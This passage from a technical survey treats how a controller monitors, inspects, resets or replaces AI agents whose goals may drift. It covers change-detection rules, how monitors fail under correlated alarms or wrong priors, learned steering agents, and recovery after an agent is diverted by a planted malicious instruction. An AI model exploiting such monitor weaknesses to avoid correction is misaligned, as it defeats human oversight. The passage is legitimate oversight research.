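All of these planners minimise an expected total. A *chance constraint* also requires the probability of a specified harmful event within T steps to stay below some limit. The controller then searches for the policy with the smallest expected total among those that meet this requirement.

Suppose harm means letting the two-mode agent run off-goal for even one step. The agent starts on-goal and has two steps left.

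| Policy | Expected cost | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run on both steps | 0.060 | 4.0% |
| Reset after any alarm | 0.131 | 1.6% |
| Reset on both steps | 1.000 | 0% |

Without a constraint, the first policy is the best. A limit of 2% rules it out, but the second policy meets the limit at a little over twice the cost. The second policy would be much less satisfactory over a longer run, because each step carries a 0.8% risk that the agent slips and the monitor does not raise an alarm. Over 100 steps, the chance of harm reaches 55%.

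To plan under such a constraint, the controller has to keep track of risk as well as cost. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), with their planner RAO\*, calculate the risk of a policy backwards, like the Bellman equation. If r is the probability of harm at the present step, then

total risk = r + (1 − r) × (average risk from the next step on, given no harm so far)

The condition "given no harm so far" requires a second belief that rules out the states in which harm has occurred. In the example, an agent that has caused no harm is certain to be on-goal after each decision, so the risk is 0.8% at every step.

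A chance constraint requires a complete model, including the probability of harm in every hidden state. Small errors matter because harmful events are usually rare. If the agent slipped with probability 0.04 instead of the model's 0.02, the second policy's risk over two steps would be 3.2%, exceeding the controller's 2% limit even though the computed risk was within it.

*Robust POMDPs* do not require exact probabilities. The modeller specifies a set of possible transition and observation probabilities, for example an interval for each, and the controller chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance. *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Suilen, 2025) gives the example of a system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. Its model depends on data about pilots' reaction times and sensor errors, and inaccurate estimates can lead to poor advice.

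If the two-mode agent's slip probability is between 0.01 and 0.04 and the monitor detects an off-goal agent with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, the worst-case risk of the second policy is 4.0%. The modeller doesn't have to specify how likely each value within an interval is, but the intervals must contain the true values. The list of states and the definition of harm must also be correct. Wide intervals are safer but may lead to a policy that resets far too often.

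Planning for the worst case can make the controller intervene less readily. With two steps left and a slip probability of up to 0.05, the worst-case threshold for a reset rises from 0.279 to 0.289, because a newly reset agent is also more likely to slip again.

The modeller must also decide whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed. Under *static* semantics, the worst case is a single choice from the set that applies throughout the run. Under *dynamic* semantics, the choice can change at every step. Suilen points out that the two give the same result for MDPs in which the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest, but generally differ for POMDPs. Suppose the monitor's false-alarm rate is unknown. If it is fixed, the controller can learn it by watching the monitor just after resets, when the agent is almost certainly on-goal. If it can change at every step, those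 observations don't help. Dynamic semantics suit an agent whose law of drift may change. They also cover the fixed case, but they make the controller more cautious.

Finding a robust policy is harder than ordinary planning because the policy has to satisfy infinitely many constraints, one for each model in the set. Suilen limits the search to policies with a fixed amount of memory and solves a sequence of simpler problems, each approximating the original around the previous solution. The two algorithms that do this converge only to a local optimum, so a better policy with the same memory may exist. But they also compute the worst-case performance of each policy they find, so a user can stop as soon as one meets the required level.

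## Deciding when to inspect, correct or replace the agent

A reset is rarely the only way to intervene. A controller may also spend resources on a closer inspection, make a small correction and observe the response, or take the agent out of service. To choose among these actions, it has to estimate the value of the information each would reveal.

### Actions that reveal something

*Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced *dual control*, in which the controller chooses an action both for its direct effect and for what it reveals. Environmental scientists study the same problem under the name adaptive management, according to *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020).

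Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the trade-off with a system that has a single unknown number. In a version close to the tracking example, the controller sees the gap x but doesn't know how strongly its pushes act on it:

x(t+1) = x(t) + g·u(t) + w(t)

The disturbance w has variance 1 and each step costs x² + u². The controller's belief about the strength g is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s. With one push left, there are three rules to compare:

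- A controller that knows g pushes by −gx/(1 + g²).
- A certainty-equivalent controller puts the mean in place of g and pushes by −μx/(1 + μ²).
- A *cautious* controller minimises the expected cost under its belief and pushes by −μx/(1 + μ² + s).

As in the earlier example of an unknown constant, a push of size u reduces the variance of g from s to s/(1 + su²), so small pushes reveal little. Suppose that x = 1, μ = 1 and s = 8. The certainty-equivalent push of −0.5 reduces the variance to 2.7, but the cautious push of −0.1 reduces it only to 7.4. The cautious controller pushes weakly because it is uncertain, so it learns little and stays uncertain, which control theorists call the *turn-off phenomenon*. Drift makes this worse because it adds variance at every step. If g also changed at random with variance 1 per step, the cautious controller would end the step with a variance of 8.4, higher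 than the initial 8.

The certainty-equivalent controller learns more here, although it never pushes in order to learn. If μ = 0, both rules choose a push of zero, and the estimate stays at zero however large the gap becomes. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) gives another example of such *incomplete learning*, in which a controller that always follows its current estimate never learns one of the parameters or the optimal policy.

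With one push left, the cautious rule is optimal, because no later decision can use the information. Probing can help only when at least two pushes remain. With μ = 0 and s = 1 again and two pushes left, a small first push u adds about 3u² to the expected cost, of which u² is for the effort and 2u² arises because the push makes the next two gaps more variable. The push also gives the controller some information about which direction works, which lowers the expected cost of the last step by about (x² + 3)u²/2. Probing therefore lowers the expected total if x² is above 3, which corresponds to a gap of more than about 1.7. With a gap of 4, the best first push is about 0.75 in either direction, and it lowers the expected total from 51 to just under 50. The gain is small because the controller has only one more push to use what it learns.

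### Approximations to dual control

Even this example has no closed-form solution. The best second push is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown quantities, and the polynomials get more complicated with each step. Klenske and Hennig know of no case where sampling has successfully solved a problem with a long horizon and continuous states. Engineers therefore use several types of approximation.

The simplest method is to add a perturbation to the certainty-equivalent action, or to require a minimum size of push. Another is to reward information in the cost function. *Information-theoretic multi-time-scale partially observable systems with inspiration from leukemia treatment* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) does this for patients who respond differently to a drug. It subtracts from the cost λ times the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predicted measurements depend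 on the unknown parameters. In the example above, the Fisher information of a push is u². The paper also caps this reward, because with a large enough λ and no cap, ever larger pushes would keep lowering the calculated cost. The designer must choose λ in advance, whereas true dual control derives the value of information from its effect on later costs.

A third approach, which Tse and Bar-Shalom developed in 1973 and Klenske and Hennig extend, comes closer to this. The controller computes the path it would follow under certainty equivalence, approximates how future observations would change the costs near that path, and searches numerically for the best current action. In *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), a supervisor instead switches between several candidate controllers, for example by choosing the one whose model best fits the data.

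*A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* notes that approximations which try to balance probing and caution are promising but lack performance guarantees. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, gives an exact solution for one class of linear systems. An adversary chooses the disturbances and the unknown effect of a single control input, and the controller minimises the worst-case result. The optimal policy adds a random term to its actions while data are scarce and becomes certainty-equivalent once it has enough. Rantzer assumes that the dynamics are fixed and otherwise known. If the effect of the input drifted, old data would lose their value and the controller would presumably have to resume probing.

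Deliberate probing is not always worthwhile. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a proof that certainty equivalence achieves nearly the best possible regret in linear-quadratic problems if the parameters are known well enough at the start for the controller to keep the system stable. This regret grows with the square root of the length of the run. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) bounds the loss from certainty equivalence in terms of the error in the parameter estimates, but neither result helps a controller whose estimates never improve.

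### What an inspection is worth

An inspection is a probe that reveals the agent's mode without changing it. Suppose that the two-mode agent has one step left, that the monitor has already reported, and that the probability of the agent being off-goal is p. Without an inspection, the controller expects to pay min(p, 0.5), as before. If it could see the mode, it would reset only an off-goal agent and pay 0.5p on average. An inspection therefore saves

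min(p, 0.5) − 0.5p

This peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. At a price of 0.1, the best actions are as follows.

| Off-goal probability p | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | run without looking | p |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | inspect, and reset if off-goal | 0.1 + 0.5p |
| above 0.8 | reset without looking | 0.5 |

When the probability that the agent is off-goal is below 0.2, an inspection would usually confirm that the agent is on-goal, and the controller would have let it run anyway. Above 0.8, an inspection would usually confirm that the agent needs a reset. If the penalty for inspecting is above 0.25, the controller should never inspect on the last step.

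A less reliable inspection is worth much less. If the controller can only take a second, independent reading from the same monitor, that reading saves 0.125 at p = 0.5, half as much as a perfect inspection. If the reading costs 0.1, it is worth taking only when p is between 0.43 and 0.54. When p is below 0.14 or above 0.69, it saves nothing, even if it is free.

In an endless run, low-cost inspections can prevent many unnecessary resets. If the controller inspects at every alarm, at a cost of 0.1 per inspection, and resets only when it finds the agent off-goal, its average cost is 0.035 per step, compared with 0.071 for resetting at every alarm and 0.060 for resetting only after two alarms close together. Inspecting at every alarm has a lower average cost than either rule as long as an inspection costs less than about 0.3, which is higher than the limit of 0.25 for a single step. Without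 a monitor, inspecting every third step costs an average of 0.063 per step, about half as much as the best schedule of blind resets.

### Quickest change detection

Some interventions, such as retiring an agent for good, could be far worse than a few off-goal steps, so they shouldn't be made on weak evidence. The theory of *quickest change detection* deals with this situation. A decision-maker watches a series of readings whose distribution changes at an unknown time, and tries to declare the change soon after it happens and rarely before.

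*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reviews the main results. Let Γ be the step when the change happens and T the step when the controller declares it. In the version Albert Shiryaev studied, the controller minimises the average delay, E[max(T − Γ, 0)], while keeping the false-alarm probability, P(T < Γ), at or below a chosen limit α.

*Shiryaev's rule* is to compute the probability p that the change has already happened, using the ordinary belief update, and to declare a change as soon as p reaches a fixed threshold A. The proof uses planning over beliefs. If a false alarm costs λ and each step of delay costs 1, the lowest expected cost from p satisfies

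V(p) = min{ λ(1 − p), p + E[V(p′)] }

where p′ is the probability after the next reading. The first term is the cost of declaring a change now and the second is the cost of waiting. Both are concave functions of p, and from this one can show that waiting is better below some threshold and declaring is better above it.

The rule is exactly optimal under these conditions:

- Given the time of the change, the readings are independent of one another.
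- The controller knows the distribution of the readings before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁.
- The change has the same known probability ρ of happening at each step if it hasn't happened yet.
- The threshold gives a false-alarm probability of exactly α.

The third condition makes the waiting time geometric. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that authors usually assume this because the geometric distribution is memoryless, so the time already elapsed doesn't affect the chance of a change at the next step. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that the exact threshold for the last condition can usually be found only numerically. A simple choice is A = 1 − α. When the controller declares a change, the probability that nothing has changed is then at most 1 − A = α, so the rule meets the limit, though it may be stricter than necessary.

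For small α, the average delay is approximately

ln(1/α) / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, the sum over possible readings o of f₁(o) ln(f₁(o)/f₀(o)). Once the change has happened, each reading raises the logarithm of the odds by D on average. The other term in the denominator accounts for the passing of time, since a change is more likely to have happened the longer one waits.

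For the two-mode agent without resets, f₁ gives an alarm probability of 0.6 and f₀ gives 0.1, so

D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.751

With ρ = 0.02 and α = 0.01, |ln(1 − ρ)| is 0.020, the numerator is 4.61, and the delay is about 6 steps. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 3 steps. Without the monitor, D would be zero, and the controller would have to wait 228 steps for the probability that the agent had slipped to reach 99%.

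The threshold of 0.99 is much higher than the reset threshold of about 0.22 in an endless run. Starting from certainty that the agent is on-goal, it takes five alarms in a row to reach 0.99, but only two to pass 0.22. The lower threshold causes many unnecessary resets, which is acceptable when the correction is easy to make and repeat. The higher threshold suits an action such as replacement, which is meant to be taken only once and for good reason.

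The delay formula underestimates the delay for ordinary values of α. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Gaussian readings whose mean rises by one standard deviation, with ρ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.99. The formula gives about 9 steps, but the average delay was 13.9. The false-alarm probability was 0.56%, so the rule was stricter than it had to be. The formula omits the time needed to overcome the initial belief that no change has happened. For the two-mode agent, the log odds of a slip are about −3.9 when it begins and have to rise to 4.6. The formula covers only the rise above zero, so the real delay is longer than 6 steps.

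### CUSUM

If nobody knows how often agents slip, the controller can't compute p. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which Page devised for quality control in factories, needs only f₀ and f₁. It keeps a score W, which starts at zero and changes with each reading o:

W ← max{ 0, W + ln(f₁(o)/f₀(o)) }

The controller declares a change when the score W reaches a threshold h. For the two-mode agent, an alarm adds 1.79 to the score and a silent step subtracts 0.81, but the score never goes below zero.

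The false-alarm probability is undefined without a distribution for the time of the change. CUSUM instead guarantees an average of at least eʰ steps before a false alarm when no change ever happens. Its worst-case delay, taken over both the time of the change and the readings before it, is roughly h/D. Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal by this standard in the limit of rare false alarms, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal.

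With h = 4.61, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 steps and the delay is about 6 steps. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for Shiryaev's rule, although the two look similar. If false alarms came as often as once in 100 steps while the agent slipped once in 50, a third of first declarations would come before the slip. Reducing this share to 1% requires an average time to a false alarm of about 5,000 steps, which raises h to 8.5 and the delay to about 11 steps.

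The difference between 6 and 11 exaggerates the advantage of knowing ρ. Shiryaev's rule requires a rise from −3.9 to 4.6, which is also 8.5, so the two rules need nearly the same amount of evidence. Knowing ρ mainly helps the controller choose the right threshold. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) applies these methods to controlling a system whose transition probabilities change, and it also switches to CUSUM when the distribution of the change time is unknown.

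### When the promised error rates fail

Both rules assume that each reading is independent evidence. The faulty monitor described earlier violates this assumption because its alarms always trigger two more. Starting from certainty, a controller that ignores this will declare a slip after five alarms in a row, when it calculates the probability of a slip as 99.5%. But the five alarms contain only two independent readings, so the correct probability is about 55%. About 45% of declarations that follow this pattern would be false, instead of the intended maximum of 1%.

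CUSUM fails in the same way. False alarms now come in groups of three, and each group adds 5.4 to the score, enough to pass the threshold of 4.61. The average time to a false declaration is 12 steps instead of at least 100.

A controller that knows how its readings are correlated can correct for this. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) shows that Shiryaev's rule remains optimal in the limit of small α for many kinds of dependent readings. The controller must calculate each reading's probability given all the earlier ones. In the delay formula, D becomes the long-run average of the resulting log-likelihood ratios, and this average must converge quickly enough. Estimating these probabilities takes far more data than estimating two alarm rates.

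A wrong slip rate affects only Shiryaev's rule. If the controller assumes ρ = 0.02 but the true rate is 0.002, then after five alarms in a row the correct probability of a slip is 95% instead of 99.5%, so false alarms are ten times as common as calculated. If it assumes 0.002 but the true rate is 0.02, false alarms are no more common than calculated, but detecting a slip takes about three steps longer. For language-model agents, the assumption of a constant rate may itself be wrong, since Menon and colleagues found that some models follow their goal almost perfectly until they are given the record of another agent that has drifted.

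Occasional inspections can expose such errors if they don't share the monitor's faults. If the controller inspects after 100 declarations and finds 45 agents still on-goal, the 1% limit is clearly wrong.

### Steering language-model agents back on course

No one has reliable versions of f₀ and f₁ for a language-model agent that searches the web or writes software. Two recent systems instead train a second model to decide when and how to intervene.

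Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the problem as a POMDP in which the supervised agent is the environment. At each step, a *steering agent* uses the goal and the record of the work so far to make a yes-or-no judgement, in about 0.3 seconds, of whether the next action matters much for the outcome. This judgement gives a priority. The higher the priority, the more likely the steering agent is to reason for about 30 seconds and write the supervised agent a short note that is visible for the next action only. The probability that it does so is the odds of the priority divided by the sum of those odds and the odds of a threshold. For example, a priority of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.9 give 4/(4 + 9), or 31%. An operator can make interventions rarer or more frequent by changing the threshold, without retraining.

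To train the steering agent, Shen and colleagues returned to intermediate points in earlier runs, tried four different notes at each, and compared the results with runs that continued without a note. They trained the short judgement to rank these points by how much a note changes the final score, for better or worse. The priority therefore estimates how much an intervention would matter, not the probability of drift. It resembles the value of an inspection more than Shiryaev's p, although points where notes tend to do harm also get a high priority. The second part of the training is meant to prevent that harm by rewarding notes that improve the result.

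In the tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered seven sets of factual questions using a search tool. The score measures word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

| Supervision | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Steering, untrained | +1.8 |
| Steering, trained, about one note per task | +6.7 |
| Steering, trained, highest frequency | +17.1 |
| Plan written at the start, trained | +3.2 |
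| Check of the finished answer, trained | +2.2 |

The unsupervised score was 42.7. The same steering agent also raised scores by 6 to 16 points for three models it had not trained with.

When an untrained steering agent reviewed every message in a team of five cooperating agents, the team's score fell by 7.1 points and the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After the steering agent was trained, the same degree of supervision raised the score by 5.3 points. Frequent intervention therefore helps only if the interventions are good, as the reset in the two-mode agent is by definition.

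These experiments measure task success, not drift. In their main illustration, an agent keeps searching for information it already has, which is inefficient but doesn't require a changed goal. The steering agent is also built on a newer model than the agent it supervises, and its instructions encourage it to name the exact search to run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better model helping with the questions. Shen and colleagues give no bound on false interventions or the delay before a correction.

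*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) covers what to do after an agent has drifted. A separate detector, which the paper doesn't provide, must first flag the step where the drift may have begun. A small language model then works backwards from that step, classifying each step as on-task or off-task. It lists any *write* operations in the off-task steps, such as sending money or deleting a message, and looks up whether each can be undone. It stops after several on-task steps in a row. If the agent has only read information, the model erases the record from the drift onwards and restarts the agent from there. If the agent has written anything, a human takes over.

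El Hamraoui and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications, after diverting the agent with a malicious instruction that made it read information but change nothing. A GPT-4o agent completed about 35% of the tasks undisturbed and none after the diversion. With the trained recovery model, which has 2 billion parameters, it completed 27.5%. With GPT-4o in the recovery role, it completed 32.5%, and with the small model before training, it completed none. The three successful conditions differ by only one to three tasks, so the differences could be due to chance.

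In a harder version, the malicious text stayed in place, for example in a mailbox that the agent would open again, so the recovery model also had to write a warning for the restarted agent. GPT-4o completed 35% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% when undisturbed, but the weaker GPT-4o-mini completed 7.5%, compared with 20%.

This procedure also has no formal guarantee, and its results depend on the detector. As El Hamraoui and colleagues describe it, the procedure never checks steps after the suspected one. If the detector correctly reports the start of a long drift, the procedure can therefore miss writes the agent made later and restart the agent as though it had changed nothing. A detector that reports the latest step would avoid this.

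### Actions that cannot be undone

Restarting an agent from an earlier point restores its record but doesn't undo its changes to the outside world. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a write *irreversible* if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that can restore the earlier state using the information it then has. By this definition, deleting a file is reversible if the agent can reach a backup. Their recovery model was least convincing at making this distinction. Training raised its score for judging reversibility only from 0.72 to 0.78, and the scores came from another language model, which may also misjudge which operations can be undone. The AppWorld tests included no drift with writes.

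Average detection delay is a poor measure of performance when a single action can do lasting damage. If an off-goal agent has a 10% chance of doing something irreversible at each step and detection takes six steps, there is a 47% chance that the damage happens before the agent is caught. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but can't eliminate it, because the monitor sometimes raises no alarm on the step when the agent goes off-goal.

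The controller can instead intervene before the action. Suppose the next action costs 100 if the agent is off-goal, which has probability p, while a reset still costs 0.5 and a perfect inspection 0.1. Before subtracting its own cost, an inspection saves an average of min(100p, 0.5) − 0.5p, so it is worthwhile when p is between 0.001 and 0.8. For the two-mode agent, p is at least 0.009 after any step in which it could have slipped, even if the monitor raised no alarm. The controller should therefore inspect or reset the agent before any such action. If one action in 20 is irreversible, inspecting before each of them adds only 0.005 to the average cost per step.

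This protection depends on the quality and timing of the inspection. If the inspection misses 5% of off-goal agents and p is 1.6% each time, there is about an 8% chance that at least one harmful action gets through in 100. If a step passes between the inspection and the action, the agent has a 2% chance of going off-goal during that step, which is 25 times the 0.08% risk per action from missed detections.

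Probing can be dangerous for the same reason. Klenske and Hennig distinguish between learning over many repeated trials and controlling a single run that can't be restarted. In a single run, the controller may be unable to return to a known state, so it has to limit itself to experiments whose failure would be tolerable.

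## Controlling without a trusted model of the drift

Most of the methods so far rely on probabilities for how the objective parameter θ moves. When no trusted probabilities are available, the controller can treat the sequence of objectives as arbitrary, as though an adversary had picked it. It then cannot guarantee a low total cost. Suppose the tracking agent's target jumps to 4 or −4 with equal probability before each step, and the controller learns which only afterwards. Wherever the agent stands, its squared distance from the target averages at least 16. The controller can still guarantee low regret against a comparison policy that faces the same sequence.

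### Static and dynamic regret

Divide the run into T rounds. A round can be a single step or an *episode*, a short run of fixed length after which the system starts again. Let Jₜ(π) be the expected cost of policy π in round t, under the objective and dynamics in force at that time, and let πₜ be the policy the controller actually uses. Then

static regret = Σₜ Jₜ(πₜ) − min over π of Σₜ Jₜ(π)

dynamic regret = Σₜ Jₜ(πₜ) − Σₜ min over π of Jₜ(π)

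Static regret compares the controller with the best single policy for the whole run, and dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret. They are equal if the same policy is best in every round.

Suppose one policy has a loss of 0 per round for the first 5,000 rounds and 1 per round for the next 5,000, and a second policy has the reverse.

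| Controller | Total cost | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the first policy | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Switches to the second policy 100 rounds late | 100 | −4,900 | 100 |

The first controller fails in half of the rounds and still has no static regret, because no single policy does better.

Regret also depends on which policies the controller is compared with. Research on linear systems usually uses the best fixed linear rule, which multiplies the state by a constant matrix. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2025) shows that this benchmark can be easy to beat. If there are no disturbances and every cost function has its minimum at the same nonzero state, any stabilising linear rule takes the system to zero and keeps it there, away from the minimum. The paper instead compares the controller with the best constant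 input, and its algorithm's regret still grows only as √T. For an agent that closes half of its distance to zero at each step, the paper's regret bound is about six times the best possible bound for a problem in which the controller could choose each state directly. But a constant input is also a poor comparison when the objective keeps moving.

Whether a fixed rule can follow a moving target depends on what the controller measures. The tracking controller measures the gap between the agent and the target, so a fixed rule that acts to reduce the estimated gap follows the target wherever it goes, and low static regret is a strong guarantee. If the target affected only the costs, a fixed rule based on the measurements would ignore it, and low static regret would be a weak guarantee.

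When actions have lasting effects, the comparison policy would have led to different states, so a fair comparison must use the costs in those states. Regret measured this way is *policy regret*. *Dynamical Linear Bandits* (2022) cites the known result that no algorithm can keep policy regret growing more slowly than T against an adversary that adapts to the controller and never forgets. For example, an agent might become permanently uncooperative after one of two possible first actions. If the controller doesn't know which one, either choice could cause this, and the controller couldn't undo it.

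### Arbitrary costs when the controller sees the state

*Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) studies the linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) without using probabilities. At each step, an adversary picks a disturbance w(t) of limited size and a convex cost function, meaning that the cost midway between two points is at most the average of the costs at those points.

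Because the controller knows A and B and sees the state, it can calculate each disturbance afterwards as x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t). It then chooses

u(t) = −Kx(t) + M₁w(t−1) + … + M_H w(t−H)

The fixed matrix K keeps the system stable. The controller learns the matrices M₁ to M_H by adjusting them after each cost. Its regret is of order √T log T against the best fixed linear rule that stabilises the system by a given margin. Agarwal and colleagues consider H∞ control too pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible disturbances, whereas their controller adapts to those that occur.

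### Reconstructing what would have happened without control

A controller that receives only a measurement y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t) usually can't recover the disturbances. *Improper Learning for Non-Stochastic Control* (Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan, 2020) replaces them with the measurements the controller would have received if it had never acted, which it can recover.

1. It measures y(t) and subtracts the effects of its own earlier actions:

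   yⁿᵃᵗ(t) = y(t) − G₁u(t−1) − G₂u(t−2) − …

   where Gᵢ = CAⁱ⁻¹B is the effect of an action on the measurement i steps later.
2. It acts on the last m values of this signal:

   u(t) = M₀yⁿᵃᵗ(t) + M₁yⁿᵃᵗ(t−1) + … + Mₘ₋₁yⁿᵃᵗ(t−m+1)
3. It incurs a cost that depends on y(t) and u(t), and learns the whole cost function for that step.
4. It calculates what this cost would have been if it had used its present matrices M for the last several steps. It then moves the matrices a small distance in the direction that reduces this cost fastest, which is a step of *gradient descent*. If they leave a permitted range, it moves them back to the nearest point inside.

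In the reversed tracking example, the agent closes half the distance to its own target at every step. The target is at 4, there is no noise, and the cost per step is x² + u². The controller observes x but has no information about the target. If it has pushed by −1 at every step for a long time, the agent stays at 2. The effects of those pushes on the agent's current position, starting with the most recent, are −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, which add up to −2. The reconstructed signal is therefore 2 − (−2) = 4, which is where the agent would be without any control.

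If the controller uses only the latest value of the signal, M is a single number, currently −0.25. Using M throughout would give a push of 4M and a position of 4 + 8M, so the cost per step would be

(4 + 8M)² + (4M)²

At M = −0.25 the cost is 5 and its slope is 24. With a step size of 0.005, the controller changes M to −0.25 − 0.12 = −0.37, which would lower the long-run cost to 3.3. The minimum is 3.2, at M = −0.4, which gives the constant push of −1.6 found earlier. If people later want the agent at 3, the cost becomes (x − 3)² + u², and the same update moves M from −0.4 to −0.16 in one step, most of the way to the new optimum of −0.1.

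Gradient descent works here because the reconstructed signal does not depend on the controller's choices. The position is therefore linear in M and the cost is convex, so the descent can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. With an ordinary feedback rule u = −Ky, the position isn't linear in K because the effect of K compounds. In the example, a disturbance would be multiplied by (0.5 − K)ⁿ after n steps.

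Restricting the controller to this form limits it very little. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can approximate any *linear dynamic controller* that keeps the system stable, and the error typically shrinks exponentially as m grows. Such controllers, which include LQG control, keep an internal state and update it linearly from the measurements. They are therefore a more demanding benchmark than rules that use only the latest measurement.

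The method handles both kinds of drift in linear systems. A drifting standard changes the cost functions, while the agent's own target enters the example only as an extra disturbance of 0.5θ(t). But the method works only if the agent keeps responding to pushes in the same way. If the agent began to close three quarters of the distance to its target instead of half, the values of Gᵢ would be wrong and the reconstructed signal would include effects of the controller's own pushes. Doyle's counterexample shows that LQG control has the same weakness.

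### Rates and assumptions

Simchowitz and colleagues prove the following regret bounds. The table omits constants and, except in one entry, powers of log T.

| Costs and disturbances | Known dynamics | Unknown dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Any convex costs, any bounded disturbances | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Smooth and strongly convex costs, partly random disturbances | a power of log T | √T |

Strongly convex costs, such as x² + u², curve upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere. Over T = 10,000 steps, regret of order √T averages about 0.01 per step, and regret of order T^(2/3) averages about 0.05.

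When the dynamics are unknown, the controller begins with N random pushes, estimates the effects Gᵢ from the results, and uses these estimates for the rest of the run. The random pushes add loss proportional to N. The estimates have errors of order 1/√N, which add about T/√N to the loss over the run. The sum N + T/√N is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), which gives the rate in the first row. With strongly convex costs, the loss depends on the square of the error, so the sum becomes N + T/N and the rate becomes √T.

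*Rate-Optimal Online Convex Optimization in Adaptive Linear Control* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2022) achieves √T regret for unknown dynamics and any convex costs, but it requires an observed state and Gaussian noise. For known dynamics and a hidden state, *Efficient Spectral Control of Partially Observed Linear Dynamical Systems* (Brahmbhatt, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the √T rate and greatly reduces the computation for systems in which disturbances fade slowly. Its regret bound is proportional to √T/γ¹¹, where γ here is the stability margin, and disturbances fade by at least a factor of 1 − γ per step. With γ = 0.5 and constants ignored, the bound is below T, and therefore informative, only for runs of more than four million steps.

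*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) also widens the comparison to a set of N policies, which can be nonlinear. In a known linear system, its controller achieves regret of order √(T log N) against them by steering towards the path that a chosen policy, or an average of several, would have followed. The policies' paths must stay within a limited distance of one another, and the cost of moving between them must be bounded.

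The guarantees for hidden states with arbitrary costs require several conditions:

- The dynamics are linear and do not change.
- The system is stable, or the controller starts with a rule that stabilises it. Muthirayan, Yuan and Khargonekar (2021), in *Adaptive Gradient Online Control*, describe doing without this as a hard open problem.
- The disturbances are bounded. A target that wanders without limit can violate this.
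- The costs are convex functions of the measurements and actions, and their slopes are limited.
- The controller learns the whole cost function after each action.

The last condition means that the objective is hidden only until the controller has acted. *Non-Stochastic Control with Bandit Feedback* (2020) weakens this condition so that the controller learns only the cost it incurred. Its regret still grows more slowly than T, but it must see the state. This still doesn't cover a standard that the controller never learns, as in Kosoy's example.

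### Variation budgets and restarts

These linear results compare the controller with a fixed policy. Dynamic regret bounds for linear control exist too, but Hebbar and Langbort note that they often need extra assumptions, such as a preview of coming costs. In finite MDPs where the controller sees the state, researchers instead limit how much the problem changes. If the cost of a round lies between 0 and 1, the total variation is

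Σₜ max over π of |Jₜ₊₁(π) − Jₜ(π)|

and the variation budget V is a cap on this sum. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate budgets for the rewards and the transition probabilities. The budget says nothing about when or in which direction the changes occur.

The simplest method is to *restart*, discarding all data every W rounds. A learning algorithm for a fixed problem typically has regret of about √W after W rounds, so T/W restarts give a total of about T/√W. Each change can mislead the controller only until the next restart, so drift adds at most about WV to the total regret. Balancing the two terms gives W = (T/V)^(2/3) and regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the results are as follows.

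| Variation budget V | Rounds between restarts | Regret bound | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 464 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4,642 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the controller discards everything it has learned after each round, and the bound is uninformative because the loss in a round can never exceed 1. The average loss is (V/T)^(1/3), so halving it requires drift eight times slower. A longer run lowers this average only if V grows more slowly than T. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) notes the same condition for its own bound of this form.

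The tracking target's random walk does not meet this condition. It moves by about 0.56 per step on average, so the variation grows in proportion to T and the bound is uninformative for a run of any length. But a controller that knows the walk's probability law has an average cost of 2.24 per step. A reliable drift model can therefore be far more useful than a cap on the total change.

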